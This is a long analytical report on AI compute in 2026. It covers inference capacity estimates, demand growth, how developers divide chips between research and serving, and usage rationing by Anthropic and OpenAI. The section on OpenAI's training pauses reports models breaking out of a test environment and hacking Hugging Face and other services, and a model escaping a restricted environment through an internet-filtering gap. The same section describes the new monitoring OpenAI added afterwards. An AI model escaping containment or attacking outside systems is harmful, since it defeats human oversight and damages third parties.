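Real racks are slower than these formulas suggest, because chips wait for data from one another and software is imperfect. To correct for this, Epoch AI used 111 runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, on Nvidia chips in various settings.

For each run, Epoch AI compared the predicted and measured times before the first token and between later tokens, then adjusted three unknown quantities to minimise the typical error. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI could separate the three effects because a fixed delay matters most when output is low, while arithmetic efficiency matters only when arithmetic is the limit.

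This correction lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from just over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The uncorrected formulas had overestimated output in the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for high-output runs. Even the highest-output runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the worldwide totals depend on extrapolation. The input column below follows from the length of each request.

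| Input and output per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | General questions | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | An average request from a coding agent | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | A long agent session | 500 million | 64 billion |

### Why long agent tasks use so much capacity

Output falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest requests, mostly because the chips process 16 times as much input for each reply. The total input they process falls only 2.5-fold, from 160 billion tokens a second to 64 billion.

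The rest of the fall comes from attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others in the context. An input 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic with the weights but about 256 times as much for attention. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a batch of about 130 requests at 25,000 tokens, compared with 869 at 8,000.

Long sessions also fill up GPU memory. By Epoch AI's figures, the KV cache for 128,000 tokens takes a little over 4 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack can hold about 3,000 sessions of that length alongside the model's weights. An agent's cache still takes up space while the agent waits for a program to finish. Operators can move the cache to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives, but SemiAnalysis notes that they have to do this efficiently.

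The figure of 500 million is probably too low for real agents. In the model, every request is new, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning. In practice, an agent usually adds a little text to a session the chips have mostly processed already, and they can reuse the cached results. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in the same article that 80% of coding agents' input is reused this way. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test, AgentX, which replays recorded coding sessions with pauses, parallel agents and repeated cache reuse. AgentX results would give a better estimate of how many agents the world's chips can support.

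### Is supply growing 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold?

Epoch AI's growth estimate combined a 3.4-fold annual increase in the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips with a 4.1-fold annual increase in their memory bandwidth. The slower trend should limit growth in the long run, and Epoch's model gave growth of about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests. The estimate assumes that the AI model and the length of requests stay the same, so it leaves out any gains from smaller models or better software.

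In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold and its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. These latest measurements differ from both trends. The 4.6-fold figure uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to count memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. For each unit of arithmetic, the world's chips became about 77% better at running agents.

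For that year, 4.6-fold is the better estimate of growth in capacity for agents because, contrary to the May model's prediction, arithmetic clearly did not limit it. The figure is less useful as a forecast because Li expects growth to slow, and each generation of chips improves some specifications more than others. A GB300 rack, for example, has 50% more arithmetic speed and 54% more memory than a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth.

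The compute of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. There are some signs that this growth is still slowing, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better memory and communication add another 40% (about half of last year's gain), capacity would grow 3.5-fold a year. That is almost the same as the May estimate, though for different reasons, and seems a sensible assumption for 2027 and 2028.

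### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Epoch AI's main evidence on demand was the number of tokens that companies process. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, about ten times as many as a year earlier. This very likely counts both input and output. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and that this was also growing about tenfold a year. The two figures overlap, since Google accounts for around a quarter of the total.

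These counts are a poor measure of how much people want AI. Many of Google's tokens probably come from the summaries it adds to search results, and Google decides when to show those. Prices also fell. At launch, GPT-4o cost a sixth to a quarter as much as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Some of the growth came from customers buying more because of lower prices, so demand at a constant price must have grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

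Use is also surprisingly low compared with supply. If the 5 billion tokens a second include eight input tokens for every output token, the world was producing about 570 million output tokens a second, or 3% of what the Blackwell chips could supply for short requests. If every request had 128,000 input tokens, the share would still be only about 8%. Yet Anthropic was already limiting use at busy times.

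Larger models explain part of this. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost customers 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half the GPT price is profit margin and that Kimi's developer charges roughly what serving costs, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to run. If all the tokens came from models that expensive, and R&D used half the chips, the 3 to 8% would become roughly 20 to 60% of the chips available for serving. Operators also need spare capacity for busy hours, and chips take months to install. But the calculation leaves out the 60% of the world's AI compute that isn't in Blackwell chips. Token counts therefore show how quickly use was growing, but not how close the world was to a shortage.

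### What if every software engineer used AI heavily?

Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, who use AI more intensively than almost anyone else. There are about 30 million of them worldwide. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a programming website, 47% of developers said they used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users.

Meta and Apple offer two examples of how many tokens each daily user might use. Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month come to about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the accompanying input. If all 14 million daily users used tokens at one of these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output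 tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could meet any demand in that range if each request had 25,000 input tokens, but only the lower part of it if each had 128,000.

The upper estimate is much too high for actual use because it treats Apple's spending limit as average spending. At $300 a day for 250 working days, 14 million engineers would spend about $1 trillion a year, and most of them work for companies much less wealthy than Apple. The lower estimate is more plausible, at least for engineers at large technology companies. It may understate their use, because Meta's average includes employees who do no programming.

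### Growth in late 2026

Google's latest figures point to slower growth. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to run Google's models, rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, traffic would grow 3.8-fold in a year. The API covers only part of Google's traffic and three months is a short period, but these tokens are a better sign of commercial demand than search summaries because customers generally pay for them.

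The number of people using Gemini, Google's chatbot, grew only about 1.5-fold in a year, so most of any growth of fourfold or more has to come from heavier use. One group's use can rise very fast. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is an extreme case, because it is internal inference rather than customer demand and the researchers don't pay for it themselves.

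Revenue is another indicator of demand. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year. If the average price of a token fell over that time, the number of tokens sold grew faster than revenue. The table compares each growth rate with the two estimates for supply. A figure above 1 means that demand grows faster than supply over the year.

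| Annual growth in demand | Evidence | If supply grows 3.4-fold | If supply grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Tokens at Google and all providers, to spring 2026 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5-fold | Leading developers' revenue | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3.8-fold | Google's API tokens, autumn 2026 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The lowest growth rate may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Companies can report only the tokens they serve, so when chips run short, supply limits the count even if customers want much more. Google was probably short of chips this autumn, since it agreed to rent some from SpaceX for more than four times what its own chips cost. Five- to tenfold a year therefore seems a reasonable range for growth in token demand. That is faster than supply is likely to grow, but the margin is much less certain than the May figures suggested.

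### Do cheaper tasks ease a shortage?

The comparison so far assumes that the average token keeps coming from a model of the same size, but smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

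If people only wanted more of the tasks AI can already do, savings on this scale would more than cancel out tenfold growth. After a year, ten times as many tasks would cost about 23% less than the original number did. The saving in compute would be smaller than the saving in money, because some of the fall in price comes from better chips, which the supply estimates already include, and some probably comes from competition reducing profit margins. Prices for a new level of performance fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think this may be because developers can briefly charge extra for it. Benchmark questions are also easier to price than real work, where somebody may have to check the result and run the task again.

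Other price measures show much less improvement. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores. The price of an unchanged model fell only about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for quality fell by about half. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and their token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price change moved by two thirds of its original value.

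The two studies probably differ mainly in which models they follow. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can do a task of fixed difficulty, while Zhu covers the range of models on sale, including those that use many more tokens. A customer who wants last year's results can now get them for very little, but one who always moves to the most capable model may pay as much per task as before, and the compute used for each task may not fall at all.

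Lower costs can also increase total use. The relationship is simple:

Compute used = number of tasks × compute per task

A model that needs a quarter as much compute per task reduces total compute use only if customers run fewer than four times as many tasks. In an interview reported by 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that an older model might need 100,000 tokens and ten attempts for a task that a newer one finishes with 25,000 tokens and one attempt. He said that when his company upgraded from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, its spending fell for a week and then rose sharply, because employees found they could do work that had been impossible before.

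SemiAnalysis's AI spending grew from less than $100,000 a year in November 2025 to $11 million a year by about June 2026. That is about $120,000 for each of its 90 employees, and more than a third of the combined cost of staff and AI. SemiAnalysis's business is studying AI, so few companies' spending will grow the same way. But the example shows why efficiency has not reduced demand so far, since each new model lowers the cost of existing tasks and makes new ones possible.

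The effect should vary by task. A person needs a limited number of search summaries, so cheaper models probably free some chips there. Demand for programming and research has no obvious limit, and these tasks involve the long requests that take the most capacity. Efficiency gains are therefore most likely to relieve a shortage for everyday users, who can switch to small models with little loss, and least likely to relieve it for companies that run agents on the largest models.

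### What "demand at current prices" means

Epoch AI described its range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second as possible demand "at current prices", meaning how much people would buy if prices stayed the same and suppliers could serve everyone. It is not a forecast of use. If demand at today's prices reached twice what the chips could supply, providers would have to raise prices or limit access until use matched capacity.

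The price is also unclear for many users. A ChatGPT subscriber has paid $20 a month for years, even as the models have improved, and pays nothing more for an extra question until a usage limit applies. Users of free services pay nothing. Demand for a free service can be very large even if nobody is willing to pay for the chips needed to meet it.

The same problem arises when supply grows faster than expected. Using forecasts of memory production through 2027, Li and Bye estimated that the coming chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. If a fifth of that compute served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue, growing fivefold a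 year, would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

So at today's prices, customers would buy 19 to 38% of the output from that fifth of the chips, or 4 to 8% of what all the chips could produce. Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough, which could cause a glut of agents. Their calculation doesn't directly contradict the May article, because it compares future capacity with revenue, while the article compares growth in tokens. But prices are unlikely to stay at today's level if so much capacity is unsold. Developers could cut them until customers found more work for the agents, or use the chips for their own research.

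Price changes are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the number of tokens served. That number can rise quickly whether chips are scarce or plentiful, but the rent for an older chip should fall as newer ones arrive, unless both are in short supply.

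## What decides how a company divides its compute?

A developer that is short of chips can do more research only by serving fewer customers or serving them less well. It gains by moving chips between the two until an extra gigawatt would be worth the same in either use. For example, if one more gigawatt of serving would earn $30 billion a year, and the last gigawatt of research adds only $20 billion a year to future profits, the company should move some chips from research to serving.

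Serving customers and research both have diminishing returns. A company with few chips for serving can keep them for the customers who pay most, but with more chips it has to cut prices or accept less valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling yields about as much improvement as the last. He expects developers to settle on a substantial share for each use, rather than 5% or 95%.

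The table gives invented values, in billions of dollars a year, for a company with 6 GW. The R&D columns roughly follow Amodei's rule, so the second gigawatt is worth half as much as the first, and the third is worth a third as much as the first.

| Gigawatt | Value in serving | Value in R&D | Value in R&D with a close rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| 2nd | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| 3rd | 30 | 20 | 30 |
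| 4th | 22 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 5th | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| 6th | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Without a close rival, the company does best with 4 GW for serving and 2 GW for R&D. Moving another gigawatt to R&D would gain $20 billion from R&D but lose $22 billion from serving. In the last column, a rival's model is assumed to be nearly as good, so a small improvement wins many customers and a small delay loses them. This makes R&D worth 50% more, and the best split becomes 3 GW each.

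Competition can also reduce the value of serving, because customers who can easily switch will not pay much more than cost. Amodei expects only three or four large developers with noticeably different models, which should keep prices well above cost. If a developer has fallen so far behind that no amount of research it could afford would win customers back, its chips may be worth more to somebody else.

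By the same arithmetic, a company that could sell any amount of serving for $20 billion a gigawatt would stop at 3 GW of R&D however many chips it added, and use the rest for serving. R&D would keep its share of a growing fleet only if a better model became more valuable as the business grew. That is plausible, because an improvement helps to win or keep every customer, so it is worth about twice as much to a company with twice as many customers. Research agents that make better use of each chip would raise R&D's share further.

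Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the share of compute spent on R&D to rise. In an August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he said that leading developers had typically put about 60% of their compute into R&D and were already moving towards more. He argued that as serving models earns more per megawatt, developers will spend the extra profit on research instead of paying it to shareholders. But higher earnings per megawatt also mean that developers give up more revenue for each chip they use for research, so his argument holds only if the value of research is rising even faster. Patel's evidence is that Anthropic kept adding compute after its revenue growth had levelled off, but lower prices or a move to cheaper models could also explain that pattern.

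### The argument for equal spending

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more compute for each answer, known as inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this choice should lead developers to divide their compute roughly equally between the two. The article starts with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much computation as a token in inference, so training a model took roughly as much compute as a year of inference.

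A simple formula explains why they might be:

Performance = log T + k log I

T is the compute used to train a model, and I is all the inference compute it uses while in service. The number k is the performance gain from a 1% increase in inference compute, divided by the gain from a 1% increase in training compute. Raising training by 1% therefore adds one unit of performance and uses an extra 1% of T, while raising inference by 1% adds k units and uses an extra 1% of I. Reaching a given performance takes the least total compute when an extra unit of compute improves performance equally in training and inference, so 1/T = k/I, or I = kT.

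Training and inference compute should be equal when k is 1, meaning that ten times as much training lets a developer use a tenth as much inference for answers of the same quality. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Raising training to 10 units would cut inference to 10, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

The article's evidence comes from an earlier Epoch AI study of several techniques, some of them for game-playing models. Dividing the ranges in that study gives a rough value of k for each technique.

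| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied k | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 1.7 | 63% |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| Removing unneeded parts of a model | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| Making many attempts, when checking is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold | 0.7 | 41% |
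| Making many attempts, when checking is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 0.5 | 33% |

These are averages over wide ranges, and the value where a company now operates could differ. Epoch AI also assumes that developers can adjust the mix freely and know in advance how much demand a model will attract. It leaves out memory limits and the falling price of compute, and warns that inference could still dominate if developers run out of ways to save on it. It therefore concludes only that neither use should be ten times as large as the other. That makes a 95% share for training unlikely, but doesn't show whether R&D will take 40% or 60% of new capacity.

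The formula implies that growth in the number of users doesn't by itself raise the share of compute used for inference. Suppose a model gets ten times as many users and k is 1. The developer could train the next model with 3.2 times as much compute and use 3.2 times less for each answer, and quality would stay the same. Total inference compute would also rise 3.2-fold, so the split between training and inference wouldn't change.

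Even if training and serving a model take equal compute over its life, the division can be unequal in any one year. If a developer trains each model in one year, serves it in the next and triples its compute annually, training will take 75% of each year's compute, because the model being trained uses three times as much compute as the one being served. With six months between training and serving, the share would be about 63%. The formula also doesn't account separately for experiments, which make up most of R&D compute.

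### Have reasoning models and agents changed k?

Reasoning models can use much more inference than earlier models, but the evidence suggests k is still fairly close to 1. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that ten times as much inference is often worth three to ten times as much pre-training. That implies a k of 0.5 to 1, with 33 to 50% of compute going to inference.

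MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses results on GPQA, the science test, to estimate that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needs about 25 times as many tokens to match it, although the paper's own token counts imply about 16 times. If a token costs the same on both models, k is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the model with less training is also about a third of the size, its tokens are cheaper and k is between 1.1 and 1.4.

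The point at which extra inference stops helping has probably changed more. According to Epoch AI's article, most techniques for increasing inference compute were barely in use when it was published. Developers therefore had a lot of room to increase inference, which would have raised its share of compute even with the same k.

None of these estimates covers agents that work for hours, and the formula may fit them less well. A poorly trained agent might never finish a hard task, however many tokens it uses, while better training could make each extra hour of work more productive. Training and inference would then be complements, and no single value of k would describe the trade-off between them.

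The division also depends on where the extra inference is used. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for users from inference used in training inside the laboratory. Longer reasoning takes more compute per response in both reinforcement learning and serving, so it can increase both uses of compute at the same time.

### Who pays for research?

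Serving brings in revenue almost immediately, while research pays off only if it leads to something customers buy later. Waiting is expensive at the scale of the data centres now under construction. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that price, 30 GW of facility power would cost about $1.2 trillion, and 30 GW of IT power would cost closer to $1.5 trillion, because the estimate assumes an overhead of 20%. Computers and networking account for about two thirds of the cost.

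Developers don't have to find all this money at the start. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. Amodei and Patel both put the usual cost of compute at $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, or $300 to $450 billion a year for 30 GW. The cloud companies' finances are also stretched. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than their combined operating cash flow.

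A developer's margin determines how much research it can fund from revenue. If each dollar of serving compute brings in r dollars, revenue covers the whole compute bill when serving makes up at least 1/r of it. Amodei used three dollars of revenue per dollar of compute in a simplified example, so serving would need to be a third of the bill. Patel said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a cost of $10 to $15 million, so a serving share of 20 to 30% would be enough. Salaries and other costs raise these thresholds, but a developer with margins like these can still put more than half of its compute into R&D without new investment. One that earned only $1.50 per dollar would need two thirds of its compute for serving.

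These margins depend on demand, and developers have to order compute one to two years before they know what demand will be. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Amodei said that if the company ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Because Anthropic ordered cautiously, it later had to buy expensive compute on short-term contracts.

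Amodei argued that once a company has committed to a certain amount of compute, demand largely determines how the company divides it. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half of it for customers. The other two rows below apply the same three-to-one ratio.

| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit before other costs |
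|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | –$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

So if sales were disappointing, the developer would have plenty of chips for research but make a loss, while very strong sales would be highly profitable but leave less compute for research. Amodei's example assumes that the developer serves everyone who will pay, but it can also raise prices or limit use to protect its research.

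Revenue has not been a strict limit so far, because investors have paid for research years before it earned anything. According to Patel, venture capital was still covering the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic at the beginning of 2026. Amodei explained the losses with another simplified case. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion. But in that year the developer also spends $10 billion training its successor, so the company loses money even though each model is profitable.

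Investors can accept heavy research spending for as long as they expect the next model to earn back its cost. They are less likely to accept it if one model disappoints, and the sums required grow with every generation. Amodei pointed out that a developer with no revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for more compute. Outside money can therefore pay for several years of this spending, but developers need growing sales to keep attracting investors.

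Investors may become more demanding once AI developers are listed on the stock market. The podcast's host gave Patel the example of a developer with 20 GW that raises R&D's share from 60 to 70%. If each gigawatt of serving could earn $100 billion a year, shareholders would give up $200 billion a year. This exaggerates the loss, because the company would probably have to cut prices to sell another 2 GW of output. Patel thought executives and boards would choose research anyway, because they expect much larger profits from more advanced AI.

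### Can a company move chips between uses?

The marginal rule works only if companies can move compute when its value changes. General-purpose chips make this fairly easy, but sites can restrict it more than chips do. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes training as concentrated in a few dozen sites, each drawing from hundreds of megawatts to 10 GW. Inference uses hundreds of sites with tens of thousands of servers each. Companies can also use a large training campus to serve users, but they cannot do a very large pre-training run at a small inference site.

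Most research does not need such a campus. Patel estimated that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 MW for about two months, and Anthropic had far more compute than that. Small experiments and the text generation in reinforcement learning can run at many of the sites that serve customers. Large runs are also harder to power, because thousands of chips start and stop together. Bashir and colleagues note that this can change a site's power draw by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second. A site planned for steady serving might need batteries or other equipment before it could host a large run.

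Some new chips are much less flexible. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) describes SambaNova's SN50, a chip designed for the stage of inference where a model writes its reply. SambaNova pairs it with Intel chips that process the input without high-bandwidth memory. The company says the air-cooled racks fit in older telecom buildings that could not take the newest Nvidia hardware without expensive changes. These are a vendor's claims, but such chips could add serving capacity in places where nobody would build a training cluster. They would be little use for pre-training but might still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so even chips that only run models would not necessarily be reserved for customers.

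Developers can also share chips between serving and research by time of day. User demand rises and falls over the day, and a developer needs enough serving chips for the busiest hours. As a hypothetical example, if serving needs 5 GW at its peak and 3.5 GW on average, research could use an average of 1.5 GW of the serving fleet without reducing service to customers. Users in different time zones or agents working overnight would narrow that gap. The research also has to be easy to interrupt, so generating separate attempts or running small experiments would suit these chips better than a large pre-training run.

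Contracts determine how quickly compute can move between companies. For example, SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting part of its compute to other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, but that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. That notice period is short compared with the years it takes to build a data centre.

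The deal also moved a large site from training to serving. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX moved its own training from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, and that Anthropic planned to use the rented compute mainly for Claude subscribers. SpaceX described the agreement as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". But Anthropic could later move some of its other chips from serving to research, so the net effect on how the industry divides its compute is less certain.

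A developer can also rent its compute to other companies instead of using it for research or serving. Patel said SpaceX had charged $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, far above the usual rate, and that Meta could do the same because it also builds data centres before finding customers for them. At those rents, a developer should keep a chip for its own research only if that research is worth more than another company would pay to rent the chip. High rents therefore tend to move compute from weaker developers to the leaders, which can earn more from it by selling access to their models.

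### What happened when OpenAI paused training?

A pause in training frees chips at short notice, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's response included pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on products continued.

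Other reinforcement-learning work quickly took over most of the compute freed from Astra in August, so most of the freed compute that outsiders can trace stayed in research. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to more secure systems. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If monitored inference made up half of R&D compute, the monitoring would add about 10% to total R&D compute. OpenAI did not say that any of the freed compute went to customers.

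The second pause began after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This time it had an obvious use for the chips, which was serving GPT-6 Astra. It had closed its $200 subscription to new customers on 10 September because demand for that model was straining its systems, according to Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).

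OpenAI reopened the subscription on 30 September, ten days into the pause, with about half the previous allowance, measured at API prices. The freed chips may have helped, but so may new capacity. *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI said cheaper models would help make up for the smaller allowance. Those models would also have eased the shortage. OpenAI has not disclosed how it used the chips during the pause, so it is not known whether any were used for serving.

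A developer has good reasons to keep its chips in research during a short pause, because it expects to need them again within days or weeks and usually has other experiments waiting. During a pause of several months, it could instead sign up more customers or rent the chips out. Longer pauses are possible, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

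A long pause could still leave a developer with less compute to serve customers later. Patel argues that developers that hold back their best models earn less from each megawatt and cannot outbid other companies for new compute. Customers might get a larger share of the developer's chips for a while, but the developer could afford fewer chips in the following years.

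## What happened to users when compute ran short?

AI companies began openly rationing their services in March 2026. Over the following months they tightened usage limits, closed a product, turned away new customers and paid very high rents for extra chips. Most subscribers' limits had recovered by May, but the rents kept rising until the autumn.

### The spring rationing

At first Anthropic was short of chips only at certain hours. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the usage limits on most plans outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The excluded hours, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon, make up 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic presumably had spare chips the rest of the time and wanted people to move their work to those hours.

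That was not enough, and Anthropic also tightened peak-time limits before the promotion ended. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced that people on Claude's free, Pro and Max plans would use up their allowance for each five-hour session faster at peak times, although their weekly allowance would stay the same. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported Shihipar's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Pro subscribers were the most affected. On Max 20x, a plan for heavy users, only about 2% would notice a difference.

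Some users fared much worse. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users who reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, or 15 times too fast. A software fault probably caused much of this. daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, reports a caching bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that multiplied token use by 10 to 20. The most dramatic complaints are therefore poor evidence of how short of chips Anthropic was.

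Anthropic also saved compute in less visible ways. It stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had lowered a default setting for how much the model thinks. A model that thinks less writes fewer tokens, so a customer could stay within the limits and still get a less careful answer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported outages, but not how many hours of service customers lost.

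On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, which was using a lot of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Users were already leaving, and downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI. App users had access until 26 April. Businesses that had built Sora into their own software had access until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

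OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it did not have enough compute, and spoke of "hard choices" about where to use its capacity (City AM, *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*). She did not put a value on the lost business. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its Copilot coding assistant in April.

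Amazon said "capacity constraints" had limited its growth, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business still grew 28% in the first quarter, its best rate in 15 quarters. Customers' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing AI models, rose 170% in three months. Amazon had evidently added a lot of capacity but could have sold more.

Anthropic eased its rationing in May, when it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, which has more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It raised its limits on the day it announced the deal, before it had all the chips. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and let software companies send many more requests to its Opus models. It did not announce a similar change for free accounts.

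### Who lost access and who paid more

The spring shortage mostly affected flat-rate subscribers and free users. Companies that pay Anthropic by the token kept their existing service because the peak-hour change did not apply to them. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that the groups were treated differently because heavy users cost the provider more, and only customers who pay by the token cover the extra cost.

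Existing customers also did better than new ones. GitHub turned away newcomers in April, and OpenAI closed its $200 subscription to new customers for 20 days in September. Both companies protected the service they had already sold but sent possible customers to rivals.

Developers rarely raised prices, the usual response to a shortage. Heim thought they preferred usage limits because everybody could still use the product. Anthropic even became cheaper. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That equals about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competition may have forced the cuts.

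Many businesses still paid more in total because they used more. By June their "sticker shock" threatened Anthropic's sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

Companies that rent chips by the hour faced higher prices. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October. Multi-year contracts normally protect customers from such rises, so small developers that rent chips as needed were more exposed than large ones.

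### Did research cause the shortage?

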